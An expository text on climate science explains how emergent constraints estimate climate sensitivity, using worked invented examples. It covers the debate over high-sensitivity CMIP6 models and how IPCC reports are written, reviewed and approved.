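An analyst who weights models by performance has to guess which present-day measures matter for the projection. With an emergent constraint, the analyst uses the ensemble itself to find an observable that varies with the projected quantity across the models, then measures that observable in the real world. Disagreement between models is useful here, because without it there would be no relation to find. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) reviews the method's promise and dangers.

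### The procedure on five invented models

Suppose analysts calculate how much low cloud cover over the tropical oceans shrinks in each of five models when the sea is 1 °C warmer than usual, and compare this with each model's climate sensitivity.

| Model | Cloud loss per degree (percentage points) | Climate sensitivity | Value on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 °C | 2.4 °C |
| B | 2 | 2.6 °C | 2.9 °C |
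| C | 3 | 3.8 °C | 3.4 °C |
| D | 4 | 3.6 °C | 3.9 °C |
| E | 5 | 4.5 °C | 4.4 °C |

The best-fitting line is y = 1.9 + 0.5x, where x is the cloud loss and y is the sensitivity. The analysts also need a physical reason for the relation. In this case, a model that loses many clouds in warm years probably also loses many as the planet warms, which lets in more sunlight.

Satellites show a cloud loss of 2 points per degree, with a standard error of 0.6. At that value, the line gives a sensitivity of 2.9 °C, compared with a plain average of 3.4 °C.

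The uncertainty has two parts. One is the scatter of the models about the line. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, give the usual formula for the variance of a prediction:

σ² = s² × [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x_m − x̄)²]

M is the number of models, x̄ is their average cloud loss, and s² is the sum of their squared distances from the line divided by M − 2. In the example, s² is 0.36/3, or 0.12, and the variance is 0.12 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 0.156. The last term grows as the observation moves away from x̄, because an error in the line's slope has more effect farther from the average.

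The other part is the observational error. An error of 0.6 in x becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 °C in y. The two variances add to about 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5 °C and the 66% range is roughly 2.4 to 3.4 °C. The unconstrained models have a standard deviation of 0.85 °C and a 66% range of 2.6 to 4.2 °C.

Even a perfect satellite measurement would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.4 °C, because the models would still scatter about the line. This figure understates the uncertainty. The calculation assumes normally distributed errors, but five models give only a rough estimate of the scatter. The standard correction for small samples widens the 95% range for a perfect measurement from 2.1–3.7 °C to 1.6–4.2 °C.

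### Snow and the seasons

The clearest success concerns the snow-albedo feedback, in which melting snow exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight and warms further. Albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, found that the feedback's strength over northern land in spring differed by a factor of three among 17 models.

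They split the feedback into two factors: how much the surface albedo falls per degree of warming, and how much the albedo of the whole planet, seen from space, falls as a result. The models nearly agreed on the second factor, about one half, so the disagreement came from the first.

The same melting happens every spring. For each model, Hall and Qu divided the drop in land albedo from April to May by the rise in temperature. They compared this with the model's change in albedo per degree of warming between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries. The seasonal value explained 92% of the variance in the long-term value, and the slope of the line was close to one, so a model's seasonal value closely approximated its long-term value.

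Nearly 20 years of satellite data provided the observed value. Three models came very close to the observed range, eleven had too weak a feedback and three had too strong a feedback. Hall and Qu warned that the satellites measure albedo at a single visible wavelength, so researchers have to convert it to the full spectrum. But the models with the weakest feedback could be right only if the satellite record overstated the spring drop in albedo by a factor of two.

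Fletcher, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Using models and satellite observations to evaluate the strength of snow albedo*, also describe the seasonal cycle as a good predictor of the long-term feedback in models. They cite an analysis that traced about 80% of the simulated feedback to the contrast between snow-covered and snow-free land. This fits a preliminary result of Hall and Qu, who found that the strength of the feedback correlated with the albedo modellers prescribe for deep snow, a value they can check and correct.

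This constraint has advantages that few others share. The mechanism is simple and works the same way over a month as over a century, the event recurs every year, and the observed quantity is almost the same as the projected one. The constraint matters most for warming over northern land. Climate sensitivity is harder to constrain because it depends on many processes at once.

### Temperature fluctuations

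Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018), in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, looked for a constraint on sensitivity in the small ups and downs of global temperature. Their starting point was a simple model of the planet as a single body that stores heat:

C dT/dt = F + λT

C is the heat capacity, and F is now a random forcing that changes from year to year. If λ is only slightly negative, the planet sheds extra heat slowly, so random fluctuations grow larger and last longer. The same weak damping makes the climate sensitive to carbon dioxide. For this model, the sensitivity is proportional to

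Ψ = σ_T / √(−ln α)

where σ_T is the standard deviation of annual temperatures and α is the correlation between one year and the next. Consider two planets with the same random forcing and the same standard deviation of 0.1 °C. If α is 0.3 on one and 0.6 on the other, Ψ is 0.09 and 0.14, and the second planet is about 50% more sensitive.

The group took one model from each of 16 centres. They removed a straight-line trend from every 55-year stretch of each model's historical run, calculated Ψ, and did the same with the observed record from 1880 to 2016. The theoretical slope of the relation between sensitivity and Ψ was 12.2, and the fitted slope was 12.1. The observed Ψ gave a sensitivity of 2.8 °C, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C and less than a 1% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C.

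The result drew several published objections. The theory holds only if the forcing is random, but the historical record also contains the effects of volcanoes, aerosols and greenhouse gases. Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues (2018) argued in *Climate constraint reflects forced signal* that subtracting a straight line from the record does not remove these effects. They tested this on ten historical runs of one model, whose average shows the response to forcing. When they subtracted that average instead of a line, Ψ was lower after about 1950.

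They also calculated Ψ from the control runs, which have no changes in forcing. Ψ was still related to sensitivity, but inserting the observed Ψ gave a 95% range of 2.6 to 5.4 °C, compared with 1.6 to 4.0 °C from the historical runs. The difference shows that the tight upper limit came from the response to historical forcing. The higher range is not a better estimate, because the observed Ψ includes forced changes that the control runs lack. When Po-Chedley and colleagues picked random 137-year stretches of the control runs, as long as the observed record, only about 7% gave a correlation as strong as the original.

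The choice of models also mattered, as adding six lowered the share of variance explained from 59% to 42%. Cox and colleagues had chosen one model per centre so that centres with many models would not dominate. They also reported that using all 39 available runs weakened the relation slightly but hardly changed the estimate.

Annan, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *What could we learn about climate sensitivity from variability*, examined how much such fluctuations could tell us about climate sensitivity even under ideal conditions. They used a model with a deep ocean beneath the surface layer and assumed it represented the climate perfectly. With a true sensitivity of 2.5 °C, 150 years of unforced fluctuations typically gave a 5–95% range for the estimate of about 1.9 to 6.8 °C.

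The upper end is so poorly constrained because the deep ocean also damps surface fluctuations, by about 0.9 W/m² per degree in this model. With a forcing of 3.7 W/m² for doubled carbon dioxide, raising the sensitivity from 1 to 2 °C cuts the total damping from 4.6 to 2.8, a fall of 40%. Raising it from 5 to 10 °C cuts the damping only from 1.65 to 1.28, or 22%, so the fluctuations look much the same. Including the forced variations narrowed the range slightly, to about 1.8 to 6.0 °C. The forced signal that invalidated the original theory therefore contains useful information, but not enough to support a range as narrow as 2.2 to 3.4 °C.

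### Recent warming

Other researchers use the warming trend itself, but only since about 1970. Cox and colleagues found no useful relation between a model's sensitivity and how well it fitted the record since 1880. The later decades are more informative because aerosol cooling changed little, so a model that warmed too fast over them probably responds too strongly to greenhouse gases.

The recent trend is more closely related to the transient climate response than to equilibrium sensitivity. The transient response is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide doubles in CMIP's gradual run. Suppose the ocean is taking up 0.7 W/m² per degree of warming at that point. With a forcing of 3.93 W/m² and λ = −1.3, the transient response is 3.93/(1.3 + 0.7), or 2.0 °C, and the equilibrium sensitivity is 3.0 °C. With λ = −0.8, they are 2.6 and 4.9 °C. The transient response rises by a third and the equilibrium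 sensitivity by more than 60%, so using the trend to estimate equilibrium sensitivity magnifies any error in the trend.

Schlund and colleagues report that Tokarska and colleagues (2020) tested a constraint of this kind on the transient response and got similar results with CMIP5 and CMIP6 models. They suggest this is because global temperature reflects the sum of all feedbacks, so the relation may hold even if an ensemble has one feedback wrong. A constraint based on a single cloud process is more vulnerable to such an error.

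The method still depends on estimates of past forcing and on separating the trend from natural swings that last a decade or more. It also assumes that the models correctly relate feedbacks over a few decades to feedbacks over centuries. The unusual warming pattern in the Pacific since 1980 casts doubt on this assumption because it may have kept global warming temporarily low. If modelling centres have tuned their models to match the observed warming, the models will differ less in their trends than in their sensitivities, and the relation between the two will be harder to see.

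### Testing the published constraints

By 2018 researchers had proposed enough constraints on sensitivity for others to test as a group. Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017) examined 19 in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, checking whether each correlation came from the process its proponents had named.

A model's sensitivity is approximately a sum of contributions from the forcing and from each feedback. The correlation between an observable and sensitivity is therefore also a sum, in which each term is the observable's correlation with one contribution, multiplied by the spread of that contribution relative to the spread of sensitivity. In an invented example, the cloud contribution has a relative spread of 1.1 and a correlation of 0.7, which gives 0.77. The atmosphere's temperature profile adds 0.3 × −0.5, or −0.15, and the forcing adds 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03.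 The total is 0.65, and the cloud term is by far the largest, so the decomposition would support a cloud-based explanation.

Four of the 19 constraints passed all the tests, six failed, three were ambiguous, and six had no explanation clear enough to test. Four of the five constraints that were older than CMIP5 lost their strong correlation with sensitivity when recalculated with CMIP5 models.

CMIP6 provided a more demanding test, because nobody had used it to find any of the constraints. Schlund and colleagues applied 11 constraints to both CMIP5 and CMIP6. The average 66% range was 51% wider with CMIP6 models, and the best estimates rose by 12%. Eight of the 11 relations were statistically significant at the 5% level in CMIP5, but only five were in CMIP6. That is still far more than the average of less than one expected by chance.

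The table combines the two studies for eight of these constraints. R² is the share of the variance in sensitivity that the observable explains.

| Observable | Passed the physical tests | R² in CMIP5 | R² in CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of low cloud cover to seasonal sea temperature | Yes | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Response of low-cloud reflectivity to sea temperature | Yes | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Large-scale mixing of air in the lower atmosphere | Yes | 0.28 | 0.03 |
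| Large-scale and small-scale mixing combined | No | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Temperature fluctuations (Ψ) | Ambiguous | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Southern edge of the tropical circulation | Ambiguous | 0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern mid-latitudes | Untestable | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Rainfall in the south-eastern tropical Pacific | Untestable | 0.33 | Below 0.01 |

The physical tests did not predict very well which constraints would last. Of the three constraints discussed here that passed, one became much stronger in CMIP6, one weakened and one almost disappeared. The comparison of cloud cover between latitudes, first proposed for CMIP3 models, has stayed significant through three generations of models, although Caldwell and colleagues called the reasoning behind it dubious.

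The seasonal cloud constraint, which gave the strongest result in CMIP6, also deserves caution. It explained 38% of the variance with the CMIP5 models its proponents had used, but only 5% after Schlund and colleagues added 11 more CMIP5 models. Because the relation depends so much on which models are available, it may be weak again in CMIP7.

### How constraints mislead

Chance correlations are common because a climate model produces thousands of variables and an ensemble contains only a few dozen models. If a researcher tests five unrelated observables at the 5% significance level, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 20 observables, it is 64%. A whole field can unintentionally produce the same effect, as Caldwell and colleagues point out, because scientists tend to publish strong correlations and leave out weak ones.

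One of the constraints they rejected dates from 2012, when two researchers mapped how tropical humidity correlated with climate sensitivity across the CMIP3 models and chose the two regions where the correlation was strongest. In CMIP5, the correlation disappeared in one region, and in the other it weakened and moved towards the surface.

Related models make chance correlations look more convincing. The five invented models have a correlation of 0.93, which has about a 2% probability of arising by chance. If each centre submitted its model twice under different names, the correlation would be the same, but the calculated probability would fall below 0.01% and the standard error of the prediction would shrink by about a fifth, even though the duplicates add no information. Caldwell and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter to a half of the CMIP5 models examined in one study were redundant.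 Schlund and colleagues treat the models as independent, as most studies of this kind do, but acknowledge that they are not.

An error that all the models share is harder to detect, because the points can lie close to the line while the real climate lies far from it. Suppose every model in the invented ensemble lacks a feedback that adds 0.3 W/m² per degree. The constrained estimate of 2.9 °C corresponds to a λ of about −1.36. Including the missing feedback would change λ to −1.06, so the true sensitivity would be 3.7 °C, which is above the 66% range. The regression would not reveal the error.

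Something similar may have happened between CMIP5 and CMIP6. Caldwell and colleagues tried two constraints based on high-latitude clouds, dropped them because they hardly correlated with sensitivity, and concluded that only tropical clouds had a strong effect. Several CMIP6 models had new treatments of clouds, and the high sensitivities were partly linked to clouds over the Southern Ocean. The earlier models had agreed about those clouds more than existing knowledge justified, so comparing them could not reveal how the clouds affected sensitivity.

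A relation can also reflect how modellers build and tune their models. Researchers sometimes look for constraints in many versions of one model with different parameter values, but these relations often fail in other models because they depend on the original model's formulas. Tuning the global energy balance can link distant regions, because modellers may offset too few clouds in one place with too many elsewhere. Caldwell and colleagues describe a CMIP3 constraint, based on the energy balance of the southern hemisphere, that relied on a link between Southern Ocean and subtropical clouds. The link seems to have come from tuning, and it disappeared in CMIP5.

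### Wider ranges and combined constraints

Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How Are Emergent Constraints Quantifying Uncertainty and What Do They Leave Behind?*, argue that the usual calculation rests on strong assumptions that are hard to defend and understates the uncertainty. The regression in the invented example treats the real climate as a sixth model scattered about the same line. An analyst who doubts this can add a term for the difference between the models and reality, as modellers do in history matching. If this term has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the total standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.7 °C, and the 66% range widens to about 2.2 to 3.6 °C. The analyst has to judge the size of the term from outside evidence, because it cannot be estimated from the models.

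The estimates also depend on the starting assumptions about sensitivity. Schlund and colleagues treat all values as equally plausible before they use the observation, so 8 °C counts as much as 4 °C if both fit it equally well. They note that spreading the initial uncertainty over the underlying processes instead would lower the estimates somewhat. The choice has little effect on their comparison of CMIP5 with CMIP6, but it matters to anyone who uses the ranges themselves.

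Combining several constraints could narrow the range but, as with models, it helps much less if the constraints are related. The four constraints that Caldwell and colleagues found credible all involve tropical low clouds, and all imply a higher sensitivity than the plain average of the CMIP5 models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the four are significantly correlated with each other and two share the same mechanism. Caldwell and colleagues decline to combine them into a single estimate until researchers understand how they are related.

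Schlund and colleagues recommend using a cloud constraint to estimate the cloud process it is based on, rather than climate sensitivity as a whole. An analyst can then add the narrowed cloud feedback to separate estimates of the other feedbacks, each with its own uncertainty. The resulting range for sensitivity will usually be wider than the one from a single regression, but a new process in the next generation of models would change only one term of the sum.

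## Handling outliers: the high-sensitivity models of CMIP6

Analysts can use a plain average when the models roughly agree with the other evidence, as the CMIP5 models did. In 2019, while scientists were preparing AR6, modelling centres began to release results from CMIP6, and a third of the first models were more sensitive to carbon dioxide than any CMIP5 model.

The new models treated ice, water and clouds in more detail than the old ones, so AR6 could not simply dismiss them. Leaving out the sensitive models would hide a serious danger if they were right, but if they were wrong, counting them equally would exaggerate the warming in every study that used the average.

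### Why some new models warmed more

In *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020) compared the first 27 models. Climate sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 °C in CMIP5, and ten models exceeded 4.5 °C. The average rose from 3.3 to 3.9 °C. When the researchers counted each centre once, the increase in spread was statistically significant, but the increase in the average was not (p = 0.16).

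Zelinka and colleagues traced most of the rise in average climate sensitivity from CMIP5 to CMIP6 to low clouds outside the tropics, especially over the Southern Ocean. Clouds outside the tropics add about 0.4 °C to the average sensitivity in CMIP6, compared with 0.1 °C in CMIP5. These clouds contain ice crystals and supercooled water, which stays liquid below 0 °C. As a cloud warms, droplets replace some of its ice. Droplets are smaller and more numerous than ice crystals, so they reflect more sunlight, and they fall out of the cloud more slowly. The cloud becomes brighter, which damps the warming. Many CMIP6 models start with more supercooled water and less ice, so they have less ice to convert and lose much of this damping. Zelinka and colleagues call this a plausible explanation that still needs testing against observations.

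The difference also shows up in the control runs, where carbon dioxide stays constant. In CMIP5 models, low clouds over the southern mid-latitudes covered more sky and held more water when the sea was warmer than usual, but in CMIP6 models these clouds hardly responded.

Forcing also contributed to the high sensitivities. In CMIP5, the models with the weakest damping also had the weakest forcing, which limited their sensitivity, but in CMIP6 the models with the weakest damping had average forcing. If λ is −0.65 W/m² per degree, for example, raising the forcing from 3.0 to 3.6 W/m² raises the sensitivity from 4.6 to 5.5 °C.

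Simulating clouds more realistically does not necessarily make a model's sensitivity more accurate. Zelinka and colleagues point out that the new cloud feedbacks agree better with theory and observations, which raises the possibility that the real sensitivity is high. But correcting one error can also expose another that it used to offset. In *Climate simulations*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) write that models should converge as they become more realistic, but that single improvements can shift a model's sensitivity in the meantime.

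The warming record was of limited help in judging the high-sensitivity models, since some reproduced it well and others did not. Flynn and Mauritsen (2020), in *On the climate sensitivity and historical warming evolution*, found that CMIP6 models warmed less over the historical period than CMIP5 models, although their average transient response was higher (1.9 °C compared with 1.7 °C). Several seemed to have too much aerosol cooling, which made them too cold in the mid-twentieth century. The location of the cloud changes also matters, because the Southern Ocean carries heat into the deep sea efficiently. Extra sunlight absorbed there warms the surface slowly, so a model could be too sensitive without having warmed too much so far.

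### Combining three lines of evidence

While centres were publishing these results, Sherwood and an international group of colleagues were estimating climate sensitivity from studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and past climates. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), they used Bayes' rule to combine this evidence. They multiplied the starting probability of each possible sensitivity by how probable that sensitivity made each line of evidence, then rescaled the results to add up to one.

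As an invented example, suppose the sensitivity is 2, 3 or 5 °C, with each value equally likely before considering the evidence. The three evidence columns show how well each value explains the evidence, relative to the value that explains it best.

| Sensitivity | Feedback studies | Warming record | Past climates | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 14% |
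| 3 °C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 82% |
| 5 °C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.048 | 4% |

None of the three lines of evidence rules out a sensitivity of 5 °C, but together they make it unlikely. Without the evidence from past climates, its probability would be 15%. Combining the lines by multiplication is valid only if their errors are independent. If the same mistake affects two of them, analysts will be too confident in the result, just as they are when they count related models as independent.

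Sherwood and colleagues found that a sensitivity below 2 °C was hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence. The cooling of the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5 °C. Their baseline calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. When they repeated it with different starting probabilities and allowances for errors that are hard to quantify, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C and the 90% range within 2.0 to 5.7 °C. The wider limits are more useful for planners concerned about unexpected outcomes.

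The group had also considered the kind of cloud change that raised the CMIP6 sensitivities. According to *Perturbing parameters to understand cloud contributions to climate change* (2023), they assessed six cloud feedbacks and estimated the feedback from brightening low clouds at high latitudes at zero, with a wide spread. They therefore accepted that these clouds may provide little damping, as in the new models, but still arrived at a sensitivity of around 3 °C, so losing the damping is not enough to make 5 °C likely.

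AR6 used the same kinds of evidence and reached a similar result, with a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. It did not treat the spread of the models' own sensitivities as a separate line of evidence, so the number of high-sensitivity models could not by itself widen the range.

### From sensitivity to projected warming

The IPCC still had to project warming for each scenario in AR6, but the raw CMIP6 average no longer matched its assessment of sensitivity. *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (Carbon Brief, 2022), a guest post by Hausfather and colleagues that expands on the Nature comment, describes the solution. The IPCC averaged the results of three studies that had adjusted the CMIP6 projections to fit observed warming, then combined that average with results from an emulator set to the assessed sensitivity. It called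 the outcome "assessed global warming".

A common kind of emulator treats the climate as two layers, a surface layer with temperature T and a deep ocean with temperature D, both measured as changes since pre-industrial times:

C dT/dt = F + λT − γ(T − D)

C_D dD/dt = γ(T − D)

C and C_D are the heat capacities of the layers, and γ determines how fast heat passes from the surface to the deep ocean. Suppose the forcing reaches 5 W/m² late in the century, γ is 0.7, and the deep ocean has hardly warmed. The surface then warms by about 5/(1.3 + 0.7) = 2.5 °C if λ is −1.3, and by about 3.3 °C if λ is −0.8. The emulator simulates a century almost instantly, so analysts can run it thousands of times with values of λ drawn from the assessed range. The resulting range of warming reflects the evidence instead of the choices of the centres that submitted models.

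The emulator and the three studies both depend on the warming record, so they are not independent. Averaging them was sensible because multiplying their probabilities, as in Bayes' rule, would have counted the record twice.

The assessed warming for 2100 is 0.2 to 0.7 °C below the CMIP6 average, depending on the scenario. Relative to 2015–2020, that is 15 to 29% less warming. But the method produces only global averages. A researcher who needs daily rainfall in Kenya still has to use the climate models themselves, including the sensitive ones.

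### Advice to users, and what they did

Hausfather and his co-authors proposed two methods for handling the high-sensitivity models. The first is to drop models whose transient climate response lies outside AR6's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C. This removes about 40% of the CMIP6 models, and the average of the rest is close to the warming AR6 assessed. Dropping models whose equilibrium climate sensitivity lies outside 2.5 to 4 °C works similarly but removes 60%.

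The second method is to organise results by warming level instead of by date. A researcher takes each model's output from the years when it reaches, say, 2 °C of warming. One model may reach that level in 2040 and another in 2065, but both can help show what a world 2 °C warmer would be like. This method keeps all the models, including those that simulate regional climate well but warm too fast. Future drought in the North American southwest, for example, is very uncertain but mostly unrelated to a model's sensitivity.

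Warming levels have drawbacks too. Users need a separate estimate of when the world will reach 2 °C. The pace of warming and the location of aerosols can also affect the results. At high levels, the sample may consist only of the sensitive models, since the others may not reach 4 °C this century under a moderate scenario.

Many researchers still averaged all the models with equal weight, or invented their own filters. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* gives the example of a study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species under a high-emissions scenario in which the world warms by about 5 °C by 2100 and 18 °C by 2300. In his talk *Too Hot To Be True*, Lange (2022) asked whether impact studies were exaggerating. He works with ISIMIP, an intercomparison of models that simulate impacts such as floods and crop losses. CMIP6 models warm faster than CMIP5 models, so simulations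 that use CMIP6 show impacts emerging earlier and growing larger by 2100. A reader who compares an older impact study with a newer one may think that scientists have discovered new risks to crops, when the only change is a faster-warming climate model.

Part of the problem is that nobody is responsible for preventing it. BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* reports that the scientists who wrote the Nature comment worried about this. The IPCC assesses published research but does not decide which models impact researchers download.

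### What screening can hide

The likely range covers about two thirds of the probability, so a researcher who keeps only the models inside it leaves out the remaining third. This is fine for estimating the most probable outcome, but it can be dangerous for estimating risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the climate is so sensitive that warming does ten times the damage it otherwise would. That 5% chance accounts for about a third of the expected damage (0.05 × 10 = 0.5, out of a total of 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45).

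The sensitive models are also useful for studying abrupt changes at high levels of warming. *Assessment of Abrupt Shifts in CMIP6 Models using Edge Detection* (2024) searched the gradual carbon dioxide runs for sudden large changes, such as a rapid loss of Arctic winter sea ice. Models with a higher sensitivity generally had more of these shifts, and many occurred at 4 to 6 °C of warming, which the less sensitive models never reached. Without the sensitive models, researchers would have had little evidence about those temperatures, though the models may still be wrong about how soon the world would get that warm.

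Hausfather and his co-authors accept much of this. They put the chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C at more than 5%, and recommend keeping the sensitive models for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. But they object that CMIP6 has too many such models, with about 18% above 5 °C, so weighting all models equally makes an unlikely outcome look more likely than it is. Researchers can address both points by publishing a central estimate from the screened models and a separate worst case from the sensitive ones.

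Some scientists want governments to give the worst cases more attention. Deutschlandfunk's *Worst-Case-Szenarien* reports that in February 2026 Peter Stott of the UK Met Office and eight colleagues called in *Nature* for an internationally commissioned assessment of global climate risks. The assessment would start with the possible damage and then estimate its probability.

### The dispute since AR6

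Scientists have challenged the assessed range from both sides. *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025), a blog post, quotes a report for the US Department of Energy that relies on a 2022 paper by Nicholas Lewis. Lewis criticised the methods, data and starting probabilities that Sherwood and colleagues used. His own analysis gave a median climate sensitivity of 2.2 °C, with a 90% range of 1.6 to 3.2 °C.

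In *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), James Hansen and colleagues argued for a higher sensitivity of 4.8 °C, plus or minus 1.2 °C. They based this mostly on the last ice age, which Sherwood and colleagues had used as evidence against values above 4.5 °C. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed forcing. With a cooling of 7 °C, a forcing of −8 W/m² gives a sensitivity of 3.4 °C, while −5.75 W/m² gives 4.8 °C. The climate scientist Michael Mann replied that the group's claims were well outside the mainstream. That is true, but it does not settle how large the forcing was.

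The newest evidence comes from the CERES satellite instruments, which have measured how much sunlight the Earth reflects and how much heat it emits since 2001. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study which found that the planet's energy imbalance is growing twice as fast as models project. It also builds on work by Gunnar Myhre and colleagues (2025), who separated the trend into sunlight and heat. In a sensitive model, the planet warms quickly, loses reflective cloud and ice, and absorbs more sunlight, but it also emits more heat because it is warmer. In a model with low sensitivity, both changes are small. The two can therefore have a similar net imbalance but different trends in sunlight and heat. The satellite measurements look more like the sensitive models.

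*A New Paper Makes Low Sensitivity Models More Implausible* (2025), another blog post, stresses instead that the trends in low-sensitivity models do not match satellite observations. Researchers had worried mainly about models that were too hot, but the least sensitive models may be outliers too.

Gyuleva and colleagues used the split between sunlight and heat as an emergent constraint on the transient response. It gave 1.8 to 3.0 °C, whereas the temperature trend since 1981 gave 1.2 to 2.2 °C. No model matched both observations. When they used only the years from 2001 for both constraints and filtered out natural variability, the estimates became compatible. They propose a range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C, compared with 1.2 to 2.4 °C in AR6, and conclude that it is becoming harder to exclude the sensitive models entirely. If they are right, the screen that Hausfather and his co-authors proposed is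 too strict, because it removes models such as IPSL-CM6A-LR and HadGEM3-GC31-LL, whose transient responses are 2.3 and 2.6 °C.

The paper's results call for caution because it is a preprint that has not been formally reviewed and it relies on a single satellite record, though ocean heat measurements agree well with that record. The split explains only about half the variance in transient response across the models. A fall in aerosols also increases the sunlight the planet absorbs, so if the models misrepresent recent aerosol changes, the effect of cleaner air could look like a strong cloud feedback.

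Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in their peer-reviewed paper, *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*. Using warming from 1975 to 2024, including the record years 2023 and 2024, they estimated a transient response of 1.8 °C (90% range 1.3 to 2.3 °C), only slightly higher than the estimate from data up to 2019. But the sensitive models do not all warm quickly, which weakens the constraint. HadGEM3-GC31-LL and EC-Earth3-Veg have almost the same transient response, yet one warmed by 1.5 °C over the period and the other by less than 1 °C.

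The two groups disagree less than their headlines suggest, since Gyuleva and colleagues also get 1.8 °C with filtered temperatures since 1981. They disagree about how much weight to give the years since 2001 and the satellite data. The longer record is the better guide if the recent surge in warming is partly a chance fluctuation, but it is biased low if the unusual warming pattern in the Pacific had been holding temperatures down. Gyuleva and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason for the higher estimate since 2001.

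More satellite data may not help much, because most of the uncertainty in the satellite constraint comes from differences between the models, and the record is already long enough to distinguish them. New models could matter sooner. In November 2026, *All things CMIP7* (2026), an online seminar run by EERIE, a European project on high-resolution climate models, presented some of the first CMIP7 results, including sea surface temperature trends. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of CMIP7 sensitivities by then.

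A narrower spread of climate sensitivity in CMIP7 than in CMIP6 will be hard to interpret, because model developers know the AR6 range and some may have rejected versions that fell outside it.

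## Assessing the evidence: how IPCC reports are written, reviewed and approved

The argument over the sensitive models is taking place in journals and preprints, and a finance ministry cannot easily tell from these which side has the better case. Governments rely on the IPCC to read the literature for them. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and nearly every government has joined. In each cycle of five to seven years, its three working groups write separate volumes on physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (ways to cut emissions), and a synthesis report follows. Every volume comes with a short summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line.

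### Outline and authors

An assessment starts with a scoping meeting, at which experts draft an outline for each volume. Governments then amend each outline and approve it in a plenary session. This lets them decide which questions the authors must answer, but not what the authors conclude.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. Each working group's bureau, whose members are scientists elected by governments, chooses among the nominees. For AR6, the bureaus picked 721 people from 2,858 nominees. They look for expertise but also try to balance regions, men and women, and newcomers and experienced authors. About 44% of the AR6 team came from developing countries and economies in transition, compared with just over half for the seventh assessment report (AR7). The IPCC does not pay authors for their time. Coordinating lead authors run the chapters, lead authors write them,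 and contributing authors supply passages on their specialities.

The IPCC published these counts for AR6. The first column adds up to more than 721 because the working groups added people later.

| Volume | Authors and review editors | Contributing authors | Works cited | Review comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science (2021) | 234 | 517 | over 14,000 | 78,007 |
| Impacts and adaptation (2022) | 270 | 675 | over 34,000 | 62,418 |
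| Mitigation (2022) | 278 | 354 | over 18,000 | 59,212 |

### Three rounds of review

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, describes three rounds of review in its *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the last. Expert reviewers sign up by declaring their own expertise, so critics of the IPCC can take part.

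Each chapter has at least two review editors. They check that the authors have considered every substantive comment and that the text reflects real scientific disagreements, but they cannot rewrite the chapter. After a volume comes out, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see how the authors dealt with an objection.

The three volumes of AR6 drew almost 200,000 review comments. At an average of ten minutes per reply, answering them all would have taken about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work. The number of comments is a poor measure of how well reviewers checked the science, because many comments concern wording and reviewers choose what to read according to their interests.

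### From chapter to summary: climate sensitivity

In their AR6 chapter, Forster and colleagues gave a best estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity, with a likely and a very likely range. They wrote that a value below 1.5 °C was virtually excluded, but that the evidence could not rule out values above 5 °C, the top of the very likely range. They therefore gave this upper bound only medium confidence, one of the IPCC's graded terms for the strength of the evidence.

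The approved summary keeps the best estimate, both ranges and the confidence levels. It adds a comparison with the previous assessment, which had a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C and no best estimate. But it omits the explicit statement about values above 5 °C and conveys that point only through the words "medium confidence". A planner who worries about the worst case therefore needs the chapter, and can find the relevant sections from the code at the end of each paragraph in the summary.

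### What line-by-line approval changes

Governments accept the chapters of an IPCC report as a whole, but approve the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence. Acceptance means that governments consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced, but have not negotiated the wording. In the approval session, delegates see each sentence on a screen and object or propose other words, and the authors respond. If they can't agree, the chair sends the sentence to a smaller contact group. The session for the physical science volume of AR6 was held online in the summer of 2021 and took two weeks.

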